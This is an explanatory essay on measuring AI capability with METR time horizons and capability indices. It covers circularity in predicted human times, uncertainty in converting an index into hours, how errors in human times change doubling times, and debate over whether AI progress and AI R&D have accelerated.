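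On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time, but the predictions as a whole explained only 45% of the variance. Most of the puzzles therefore probably took people similar amounts of time, and guessing the average for every puzzle might also have come within a factor of two for most of them. Liu and colleagues left out the puzzles that no AI system solved, where the predictions would have been least reliable.

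The straight line is a particular problem between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship is flat, so a task's difficulty is very little help in predicting how long it takes people. The predicted times for SWE-bench Verified cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, within this range.

BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro by horizon, as METR does, but its horizon for the best system, two hours, is less than half of the roughly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

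Part of the gap may arise because Liu and colleagues fitted their line to predict human time from difficulty. That is the right direction for estimating the human time of an untimed task, but a time horizon needs a line that predicts the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time. The two lines differ whenever the points scatter, because each pulls its predictions towards the average. With an R² of 0.81, switching to the second line would put every horizon 1.23 times as far from the suite's average on a logarithmic scale. If the average METR task took five minutes, for example, a two-hour horizon would become 4.2 hours. The doubling time would fall from 6 months to just under 5. Switching lines would overcorrect if much of the scatter comes from errors in the human times.

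The benchmarks also have few AI systems in common. Only six of the systems with results on METR's tasks also have results on SWE-bench Verified, and the newest of the six is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No system with METR results has results on GDPval or MLE-bench, so those two are linked to METR's tasks only through other benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have no METR results in the table.

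Liu and colleagues tested whether missing results matter by deleting up to 70% of the results at random and fitting again. The order of task difficulties barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 after the largest deletion. In the real data, though, whole groups of systems never attempted whole benchmarks, so the gaps are not random. A wrong link would shift every task on a benchmark together and leave the order within it intact.

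### The circularity problem

When a task's human time is predicted from AI results, it is the task's difficulty for AI systems converted into minutes. It will agree with that difficulty however long people actually take, so it can't be used to test whether human time predicts AI results.

BRIDGE's approach could greatly overestimate how long computer-use tasks take people. OSWorld's tasks typically take people a little under two minutes but, by METR's figures, are as hard for AI systems as software tasks that take people 40 to 100 times as long. If BRIDGE included OSWorld, it would therefore predict human times of 75 minutes to three hours for a typical OSWorld task. The best systems would then appear to have the same time horizon for computer use as for software, which would hide the most striking difference between the two kinds of work.

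Something similar happens in Liu and colleagues' own results. They report that the best systems reach 50% success on tasks of about 1.4 to 2.5 hours across METR's suite, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and GDPval. The four benchmarks agree because the fit gives each system one ability and the line converts that ability into one human time. Their curves therefore have to cross 50% at the same place, so the agreement isn't evidence that the benchmarks confirm each other. The differences between benchmarks come from smoothing.

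The argument for using a straight line is circular too. Liu and colleagues assume that ability rises steadily over time, note that METR's horizons grow exponentially, and conclude that ability should rise in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Because this argument relies on METR's exponential trend, the method can't provide independent evidence for that trend. The plotted METR tasks do support a roughly straight line, but they are also METR's data. BRIDGE adds evidence from other benchmarks about how fast ability has risen since METR's first suite.

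Timing people on some of the new tasks would remove the circularity, provided the researchers predicted the times first. If the measured times on one benchmark were consistently shorter than predicted, that benchmark would need its own line relating difficulty to human time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) usually gets its hours from the other end, through AI systems whose horizons METR has measured. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues introduced in November 2025. They worked with average scores on whole benchmarks, since results on single questions are often unavailable:

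logit(expected score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A steep slope means its questions are of similar difficulty, so scores rise from low to high over a short range of capability. If a benchmark is hard for systems that do well elsewhere, the fit gives it a high difficulty, and a system that scores well on it gets a high capability. One drawback of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

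The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on any scale of this kind. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Refitting the index with new results can also change the values of old systems slightly. Translating the values into expected scores on familiar benchmarks is one way to interpret them without using hours. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7% on the Mock AIME maths contest and GPT-5 got 87%.

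### From an index to hours

METR can't measure every AI system. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent systems without a time horizon. An index value is often available sooner, so people use it to estimate the missing horizon, as Naam did for his comparison with company data.

Ho and colleagues took the systems that had both a capability estimate and a METR horizon, and fitted a straight line from capability C to the logarithm of the horizon in about 60% of them. The result, in minutes, was

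horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the remaining 40%, the formula explained 85% of the variance in log horizons. Its results for five well-known systems can be compared with METR's measurements on Time Horizon 1.1, a later version of the suite than the one used for the fit:

| AI system | Capability | Converted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
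| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 120 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 203 min |

The estimate is furthest off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues found signs that Anthropic's systems are better at coding, and worse at tasks involving images, than their overall capability suggests. METR's suite is mostly software tasks, so a general index will tend to underestimate the horizons of such systems.

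Single benchmarks usually predict horizons less well. Across the 18 that Ho and colleagues could test, the median benchmark explained 62% of the variance. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every system the average horizon, even though it also consists of software tasks. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten systems.

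High percentages are easy to reach here because capability and horizons both rose so much over the period. It is harder to predict which of two systems released in the same month has the longer horizon.

### A conversion with invented numbers

Suppose METR has measured the horizons of several AI systems whose values on some index range from 100 to 120. Their average value is 110, their typical horizon is two hours, and the best-fitting line has the horizon doubling every 5 points. A new system with a value of 115 is 5 points above the average, so its estimated horizon is double the typical one, or four hours.

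With so few systems, the line's slope is uncertain. The data might fit almost as well if a doubling took 4 points or 6. All three lines pass through two hours at 110, but they spread apart on either side:

| Index value | 6 points per doubling | 5 points | 4 points | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h | 1 |
| 120 (end of the data) | 6.3 h | 8 h | 11.3 h | 1.8 |
| 130 | 20 h | 32 h | 64 h | 3.2 |
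| 140 | 64 h | 128 h | 362 h | 5.7 |

The error in doublings equals the distance from the average multiplied by the error in the slope. Because each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, an error that grows linearly in doublings grows exponentially in hours. The lines differ by less than a factor of two within the data, so checking them against the measured systems would hardly help to choose between them.

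Current AI systems are well into the uncertain range. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that roughly 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 24 points above GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 203 minutes, 5 points per doubling gives Claude Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 94 hours. The estimate would be 54 hours with 6 points per doubling and 217 hours with 4.

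The index values are uncertain as well. In its figures for record-setting systems, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a value of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. At 5 points per doubling, the upper end implies a horizon 2.3 times as long as the lower end does. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates these uncertainties (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

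### Six answers for Claude Mythos Preview

Several people tried to predict the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in this way. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used an index based on the scores that AI companies report for their own systems. Mythos Preview had a value of 186.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 177.0, the highest of the 19 systems with METR horizons. Donahue fitted six kinds of curve to the 19 systems, and each explained at least 90% of the variance in log horizons. The six curves' predictions for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours.

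He preferred the fit to the 14 newest systems, where a straight line and a quadratic curve both gave about 16 hours. When he left out one system at a time and predicted it from the others, the straight line's typical error was 9%. That test mostly involves predicting between known systems, which is easier than predicting beyond the last one. The preferred line put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, well below METR's 12.

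*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, used Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic publishes it only as a plot, so the consultant estimated the values from the plot. The fit explained more than 99% of the variance and predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later seems to have recalculated its values from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the fit and got 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview, although the model itself had not changed.

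| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, cubic curve, all systems | 7.7 h | not given |
| Donahue, straight line, all systems | 15.9 h | 2.8 h |
| Donahue, straight line, newest systems | 16.4 h | 2.7 h |
| Donahue, quadratic curve, all systems | 27.1 h | 4.3 h |
| Anthropic's index, recalculated | 33.8 h | 4.6 h |
| Anthropic's index, first values | 40.3 h | 5.5 h |
| METR's measurement of an early version | over 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

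METR's result does not settle which method was best. The 50% horizon was too long to measure reliably, and METR tested an earlier version than the one the predictions covered. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, so the released version may well have had a longer horizon.

METR now has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues present in their November 2026 update. An index can still distinguish between AI systems at levels where human times are unavailable, but converting its scores into hours requires tasks with known human times at those levels.

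### How each design can fail

| Design | Main weakness | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pure anchoring, as in METR's horizon | Bad human times | Tasks are in the wrong place on the scale, and so are the AI systems |
| Pure overlap linking, as in the ECI | Missing overlap | The distance between old and new systems is uncertain |
| Mixture, as in BRIDGE or an index converted into hours | Unstable conversion | Abilities may be right while the hours are wrong |

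Suppose METR has recorded every task over four hours as taking twice as long as it does. With pure anchoring, the strongest systems' estimated horizons would be too long, and no single system's results would reveal the mistake. Overlap linking wouldn't be affected, since it doesn't use human times. With the mixture, the estimated abilities would stay nearly the same, and only their conversion into hours would be less accurate. The mixture could also reveal the error, because the long tasks would be easier for AI systems than a line fitted to the shorter tasks predicts.

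Now suppose the human times are right, but no AI system has taken both an old suite and a new one. Overlap linking can't compare the suites, while pure anchoring and the mixture still can if both suites have human times. BRIDGE has no human times for GDPval or MLE-bench, so for these it needs both a sound chain of shared systems and a conversion that holds for new kinds of work.

The mixture is therefore the safest of the three only when each suite has some timed tasks and several systems have attempted more than one suite. If the budget allows only a little more timing, very long tasks are the best choice, because the conversion to human time is least certain there and the newest AI systems fall in that range.

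## How the choice of anchor changes the measured trend

If METR revised the human completion times of its tasks, every AI system's time horizon would change. Depending on how the size of the revision varied with task length, the doubling time could stay the same, lengthen or shorten, or the trend could stop being exponential.

### Shifting, stretching and bending the scale

Suppose METR found that all its human times were twice as long as they should be, and halved them. Every time horizon would also halve. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, all the points would move down by the same distance, so the slope of the trend line and the doubling time would not change. AI systems would reach any given horizon one doubling time later than METR had forecast.

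The doubling time does change if the error depends on task length. In the simplest case, each corrected time t′ is related to the recorded time t by

t′ = c × t^k

or, in logarithms,

log t′ = log c + k × log t

The constant c shifts the scale, as in the halving example. The exponent k stretches it if k is above 1 and compresses it if k is below 1. Time horizons are human times, so the same formula converts them. When the recorded horizon doubles, the corrected one grows by a factor of 2^k, which is k doublings. Therefore

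corrected doubling time = recorded doubling time / k

METR can't determine c or k from AI results on the suite. If it replaced every t with t′ and refitted its success curves, each curve's slope b would become b/k, and all the predicted success rates would stay the same. METR would need better human times to detect the error.

Here is an invented case of the kind Witkin worries about. Baseliners take 5 times as long as the right people on tasks recorded as 16 minutes, and 18 times as long on tasks recorded as 16 hours. (METR's contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its maintainers, but linking the low figure to short tasks and the high one to long tasks is an assumption.)

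| Recorded time | Inflated by | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 5 | 3.2 minutes |
| 16 hours | 18 | 53 minutes |

The recorded times differ by a factor of 60 and the corrected times by about 17, so k is log 17 / log 60, or 0.69. Dividing by k lengthens a recorded doubling time of 7 months to about 10 months, so the horizon grows 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

If the inflation were 18-fold at 16 minutes and 5-fold at 16 hours, k would be 1.31 and the doubling time would fall to 5.3 months. METR's small comparison with its maintainers is weak evidence that inflation does shrink as tasks get longer.

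The effect on the doubling time also depends on the range of task lengths over which the inflation grows. In the first version of the example, the inflation grows by a factor of 3.6 over a 60-fold range. If it grew by the same factor over a 10,000-fold range, k would be 0.86, and a doubling time of 7 months would become only about 8. The doubling time would double if the inflation grew by a factor of 100 over the 10,000-fold range, or by a factor of just under 8 over the 60-fold range.

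Errors in human times can also distort the scale by different amounts at different task lengths. Suppose METR measures a horizon that doubles every 7 months, and its human times are accurate for tasks of up to one hour. For longer tasks, each recorded doubling of human time might really be two doublings, or only half of one.

| Month | Recorded horizon | If long tasks take longer than recorded | If long tasks take less time than recorded |
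|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 7 | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 14 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 21 | 2 h | 4 h | 1 h 25 min |
| 28 | 4 h | 16 h | 2 h |

The recorded trend is a perfect exponential. If long tasks actually take longer than recorded, progress speeds up at the one-hour mark and the doubling time falls to 3.5 months. If they take less time than recorded, the doubling time rises to 14 months. Tom Cunningham has warned of this kind of error in METR's long tasks.

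The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes has a similar effect. If AI systems gained ability at a constant rate, their corrected horizons would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30, then return to roughly their earlier growth rate.

### The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified

When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the horizon's doubling time for AI systems released in 2024 was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's suite and 6 times on SWE-bench Verified.

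The suspected cause is the annotators' time estimates, which were too short mainly for the easy tasks. This error makes the easy and hard tasks look further apart on the scale than they are.

The six tasks that METR timed allow a rough check of this explanation. The easiest band had an assigned time of 3.9 minutes, but its tasks took baseliners about 33 minutes. The band of one to four hours had an assigned time of two hours, its logarithmic midpoint, and its two timed tasks took about two and a half hours. The assigned times differ by a factor of 31 and the measured times by a factor of only about 4.5, which gives a k of 0.44. Dividing 70 days by 0.44 gives about 160 days, close to the 143 days from METR's suite.

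With only six tasks, the close match must be partly luck. AI systems may also have improved faster at fixing bugs in open-source projects than at METR's other tasks, but the human times alone could plausibly account for the whole difference. The same doubt applies to METR's estimated doubling times for other domains, where the human times were often rough guesses too.

### How a new task suite changed the trend

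Changing the task suite can also change the measured trend, even when the human times are as good as before. On the original suite, the horizons of the best AI systems since 2023 doubled every 165 days (95% confidence interval 129 to 211). On Time Horizon 1.1, METR got 131 days (107 to 161), which raises the yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

The trend became steeper because the horizons of older systems fell and those of newer ones rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. METR had also changed the software for running agents, but it ran three AI systems on both suites with the old software, so the effect of the tasks can be seen separately:

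| AI system | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 116 min |

From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew about 10-fold on the original tasks and about 19-fold on the new ones. Chance differences between runs account for some of this gap, but the software does not.

METR had revised some human times, but adding tasks to a suite can change its trend even if every human time is accurate. Weak systems score lower if the added short tasks happen to be hard for their length, and strong systems score higher if the added long tasks happen to be easy for theirs. METR calls such a shift a natural result of enlarging a suite without rigid selection rules.

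The new estimate of 131 days falls just inside the original suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. A shift this large is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR also used 11 leading AI systems for the new trend instead of 17.

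The doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, but METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new horizons of later systems. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, and more of the growth now falls in recent years.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, treats the update as confirmation that AI progress sped up in 2024, from roughly threefold growth a year to tenfold. It predicts a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The original suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days for systems since 2024, which is about tenfold growth a year. The new suite gives 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. Both suites therefore suggest faster growth since 2024, but their estimates of the rate differ considerably.

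### Why METR trusts slopes more than levels

METR has always been more confident in the speed of the trend than in the horizon of any single AI system. Kwa and colleagues explain that most of the errors are shared across systems. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for their length, all the horizons come out too long together, and the line through them has the same slope. The doubling time also barely changed when Kwa and colleagues weighted the tasks differently or fitted the line in other standard ways, or in ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis.

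An error shared by all the horizon estimates only shifts the forecast dates, so Kwa and colleagues say that even if the horizons are off by a factor of 10, the trend implies that in under a decade AI systems will be able to do many software tasks that take humans days or weeks.

This defence is strongest for the trend since 2019. The horizon grew almost 10,000-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the inflation of human times had grown 3.6-fold over that range, as in the invented example, the true doubling time would be only 16% longer than the measured one.

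The trend since 2024 is much more sensitive to this error. The horizon grew only about 64-fold from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, so the same growth in the error would lengthen the doubling time by around 45%. Most of the tasks without measured human times also fall in this range, and a bias from assigning stronger baseliners to harder tasks would matter most here. Estimates of whether progress has recently sped up therefore rely on the least certain part of the trend.

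### METR's update of November 2026

The November update extends the scale to tasks whose human times are even harder to get. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review report, writes that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on a suite with much longer tasks, whose human times METR estimated.

When task times are estimated, errors in the estimates can change the measured rate of progress. Suppose the best horizon rises from 16 hours to 256, which is four doublings. If METR's estimates are right for 16-hour tasks but four times too long for 256-hour ones, the true horizon has risen only to 64 hours. That is two doublings, so the true doubling time is twice as long as the measured one. Barry reckons that errors of this size are plausible for individual tasks. They would distort the trend if the same people consistently overestimated long projects.

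Timing people on tasks that take several weeks would be very expensive, so researchers may have to rely on estimates. They can partly check an estimate by timing people on separate stages of a long task and comparing the total with the estimate, but this leaves out the time needed to fit the stages together.

Kinniment and colleagues' appendices cover the statistical model behind METR's index, the MCI, as well as the estimation of task difficulty and diagnostics for the time horizon. If growth in the time horizon accelerated but growth in an index built without human times did not, the conversion into hours would be an obvious possible cause of the difference.

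Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the original paper put it at seven months since 2019. Four months is close to the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gives for systems since 2023. The seven-month and four-month figures are both correct for their own period and task suite, so a quoted doubling time means little without those details.

METR also tested work that depends on judgement, for which human completion time may be a poor guide to difficulty. In one test, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which has improved AI systems' coding and mathematics, is much harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. If AI systems improve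 more slowly at such work, adding it to a task suite will lengthen the measured doubling time, even if every human completion time is accurate.

### Several curves fit the same points

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a small number of AI systems may not be enough to identify the shape of the trend. Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in February 2026 and concluded that the data can't distinguish between different trajectories.

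Two hypothetical curves both rise from 5 minutes to 320 minutes in 18 months, which is six doublings. One doubles every 3 months. The other takes 3.8 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 min | 5 min |
| After 9 months | 40 min | 29 min |
| After 18 months | 320 min | 320 min |
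| Time for the next six doublings | 18 months | under 10 months |

Halfway through, the two curves differ by a factor of less than 1.4. GPT-5's measured horizon changed by more than that when METR updated its suite. But the curves give very different forecasts. With a shrinking doubling time, the horizon reaches 341 hours, or about two working months, in roughly half the time it takes on the other curve. It becomes infinite about 20 months after the last data point, because infinitely many of the shrinking doubling times fit into a finite period.

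METR still fits an exponential because the alternatives it tried in 2025 fitted poorly and growth has shown no sign of slowing. A logistic curve, which levels off at some maximum, looks like an exponential in its early part, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the maximum. METR therefore sees no use in fitting a logistic curve yet.

These are good reasons for using an exponential as the default, but they don't exclude a gentle acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and suggested that progress might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. Such data would fit either a single speed-up in 2024 or a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, and the two lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

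Moss's other main finding, that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, affects the trend much less. If they are all wrong by the same factor of 10, their doubling time is still right, but the forecast dates shift by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months if the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days.

### Lewis's case against every scale

More data could settle which curve describes the growth of horizons in hours. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that knowing the curve would still not reveal how fast AI capability grows. He says that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so one unit can represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale.

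Lewis compares this with measuring people. Someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast, because the stopwatch measures speed. But someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four, because the test ranks the two people without measuring how far apart they are. Even though running speed has well-defined units, we wouldn't say that a footballer who runs 10% faster is a 10% better player.

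Human time has good units too, as two hours is exactly twice as long as one, but Lewis objects that hours are not units of capability. He notes that each doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points on the suite's total score. The same progress looks exponential when plotted in hours, but looks like a roughly straight line that becomes steeper in 2024 when plotted as a score.

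He also suggests that the hours grow exponentially because each fixed increase in a task's difficulty multiplies the time people need by a constant factor. He would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics, while a doctoral student would need far less time. Few people would conclude that the student's ability is greater by the same factor. If human completion times generally scale this way, they would turn steady gains in an AI system's ability into exponential growth in its horizon.

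Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to odd results. By the figures Lewis uses, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Read literally, the step between these two neighbouring versions would be larger than all progress in AI up to Claude Opus 4.5. Multiplying the hours by a constant to allow for messier work doesn't change this, because it keeps the steps in the same proportions.

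Lewis admits that intuition may be what is wrong. People perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale and might judge ability the same way. Time could still be the right unit for measuring productivity, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

His argument is convincing against claims about how much better one AI system is than another, but less convincing against forecasts about task length in hours. For example, someone can use the trend in hours to forecast when AI systems will complete software tasks that take people a month, without claiming that capability doubles every few months.

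### The 2024 acceleration on different scales

The choice of scale matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in the doubling rate of METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

Uneven units on one of the scales can explain this gap. Suppose AI systems' scores on an index rise by 10 points a year and later, in the upper range, by 20. If a point in that range represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, progress hasn't accelerated. Stretching the whole scale evenly can't explain the gap, because doubling every value gives rises of 20 and 40 points a year, and the later rate is still twice the earlier one.

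Comparing speeds over the same stretch of the scale avoids the problem. Suppose developer A takes 12 months to get from 130 to 140 points and developer B takes 6. B is faster over that stretch on any scale that keeps AI systems in the same order. A single record of the best AI systems doesn't allow this comparison, because the record passes each level only once.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures. It found one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of AI systems to test for acceleration.

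Lewis thinks the agreement between the measures may be misleading because they could share a defect. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate AI systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that newer systems are trained for. He argues that METR's suite has a similar shift, from one-step SWAA questions to HCAST tasks that need many steps in a row. On those tasks, a small gain per step can produce a large gain in success. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the chance of getting 20 steps right from 36% to 67%. Steady progress would then seem to speed up once AI systems reached the multi-step tasks. WeirdML is a single benchmark without such a shift, and its trend shows no acceleration.

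Lewis's explanation doesn't fit the timing of METR's horizons very well. GPT-4 had already solved 98% of the SWAA questions in 2023, so the seam between SWAA and HCAST could make progress look faster after GPT-4 than before it. The seam is a weaker explanation for why horizons grew faster after the start of 2024 than in 2023, when the best systems were already on the HCAST side. Lewis's explanation remains a serious possibility for the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose new benchmarks arrived mostly from 2024 onwards.

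### Acceleration at Anthropic

A newer claim of acceleration also rests partly on an index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain, but has no decisive evidence.

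In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Results from Anthropic's public AI systems alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old speed. Mowshowitz says the company's internal systems, which METR included, rule out that explanation.

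A bend in the index could produce this result if a point gained after October 2025 represents less improvement than one gained before. It would have to represent only about 53% as much to fully explain a 1.9-fold acceleration, or 77% as much to explain a 1.3-fold acceleration. The bend needed to explain the smaller acceleration is mild and would be hard to notice.

Over the range where METR has measured horizons, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the index, so both scales should give about the same acceleration. But many of the systems in question have horizons above 16 hours, where METR considers its Time Horizon 1.1 measurements unreliable, so converting the index into hours doesn't settle whether the acceleration depends on the scale.

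Besides the index, METR drew on interviews with Anthropic staff and on data Anthropic provided about training, computing power and benchmark results, along with analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Some of this evidence, such as how much faster researchers finish a given task with AI, doesn't depend on a capability scale. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the conclusion depends on the index.

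The choice of scale matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI rather than something else, such as more computing power.

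If Anthropic measured capabilities in hours, even a steady exponential would keep meeting the speed condition. A time horizon that doubles every four months might gain one hour, then two, then four over successive four-month periods, so its speed in hours doubles each period. Measured in the logarithm of hours, its speed is constant, and only a halving of the doubling time would meet the condition. On a benchmark where scores are close to 100%, progress would appear to slow down regardless of the actual pace.

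Cotra reads METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but it based this on the progress it expects from future AI systems, not on what it had observed so far.
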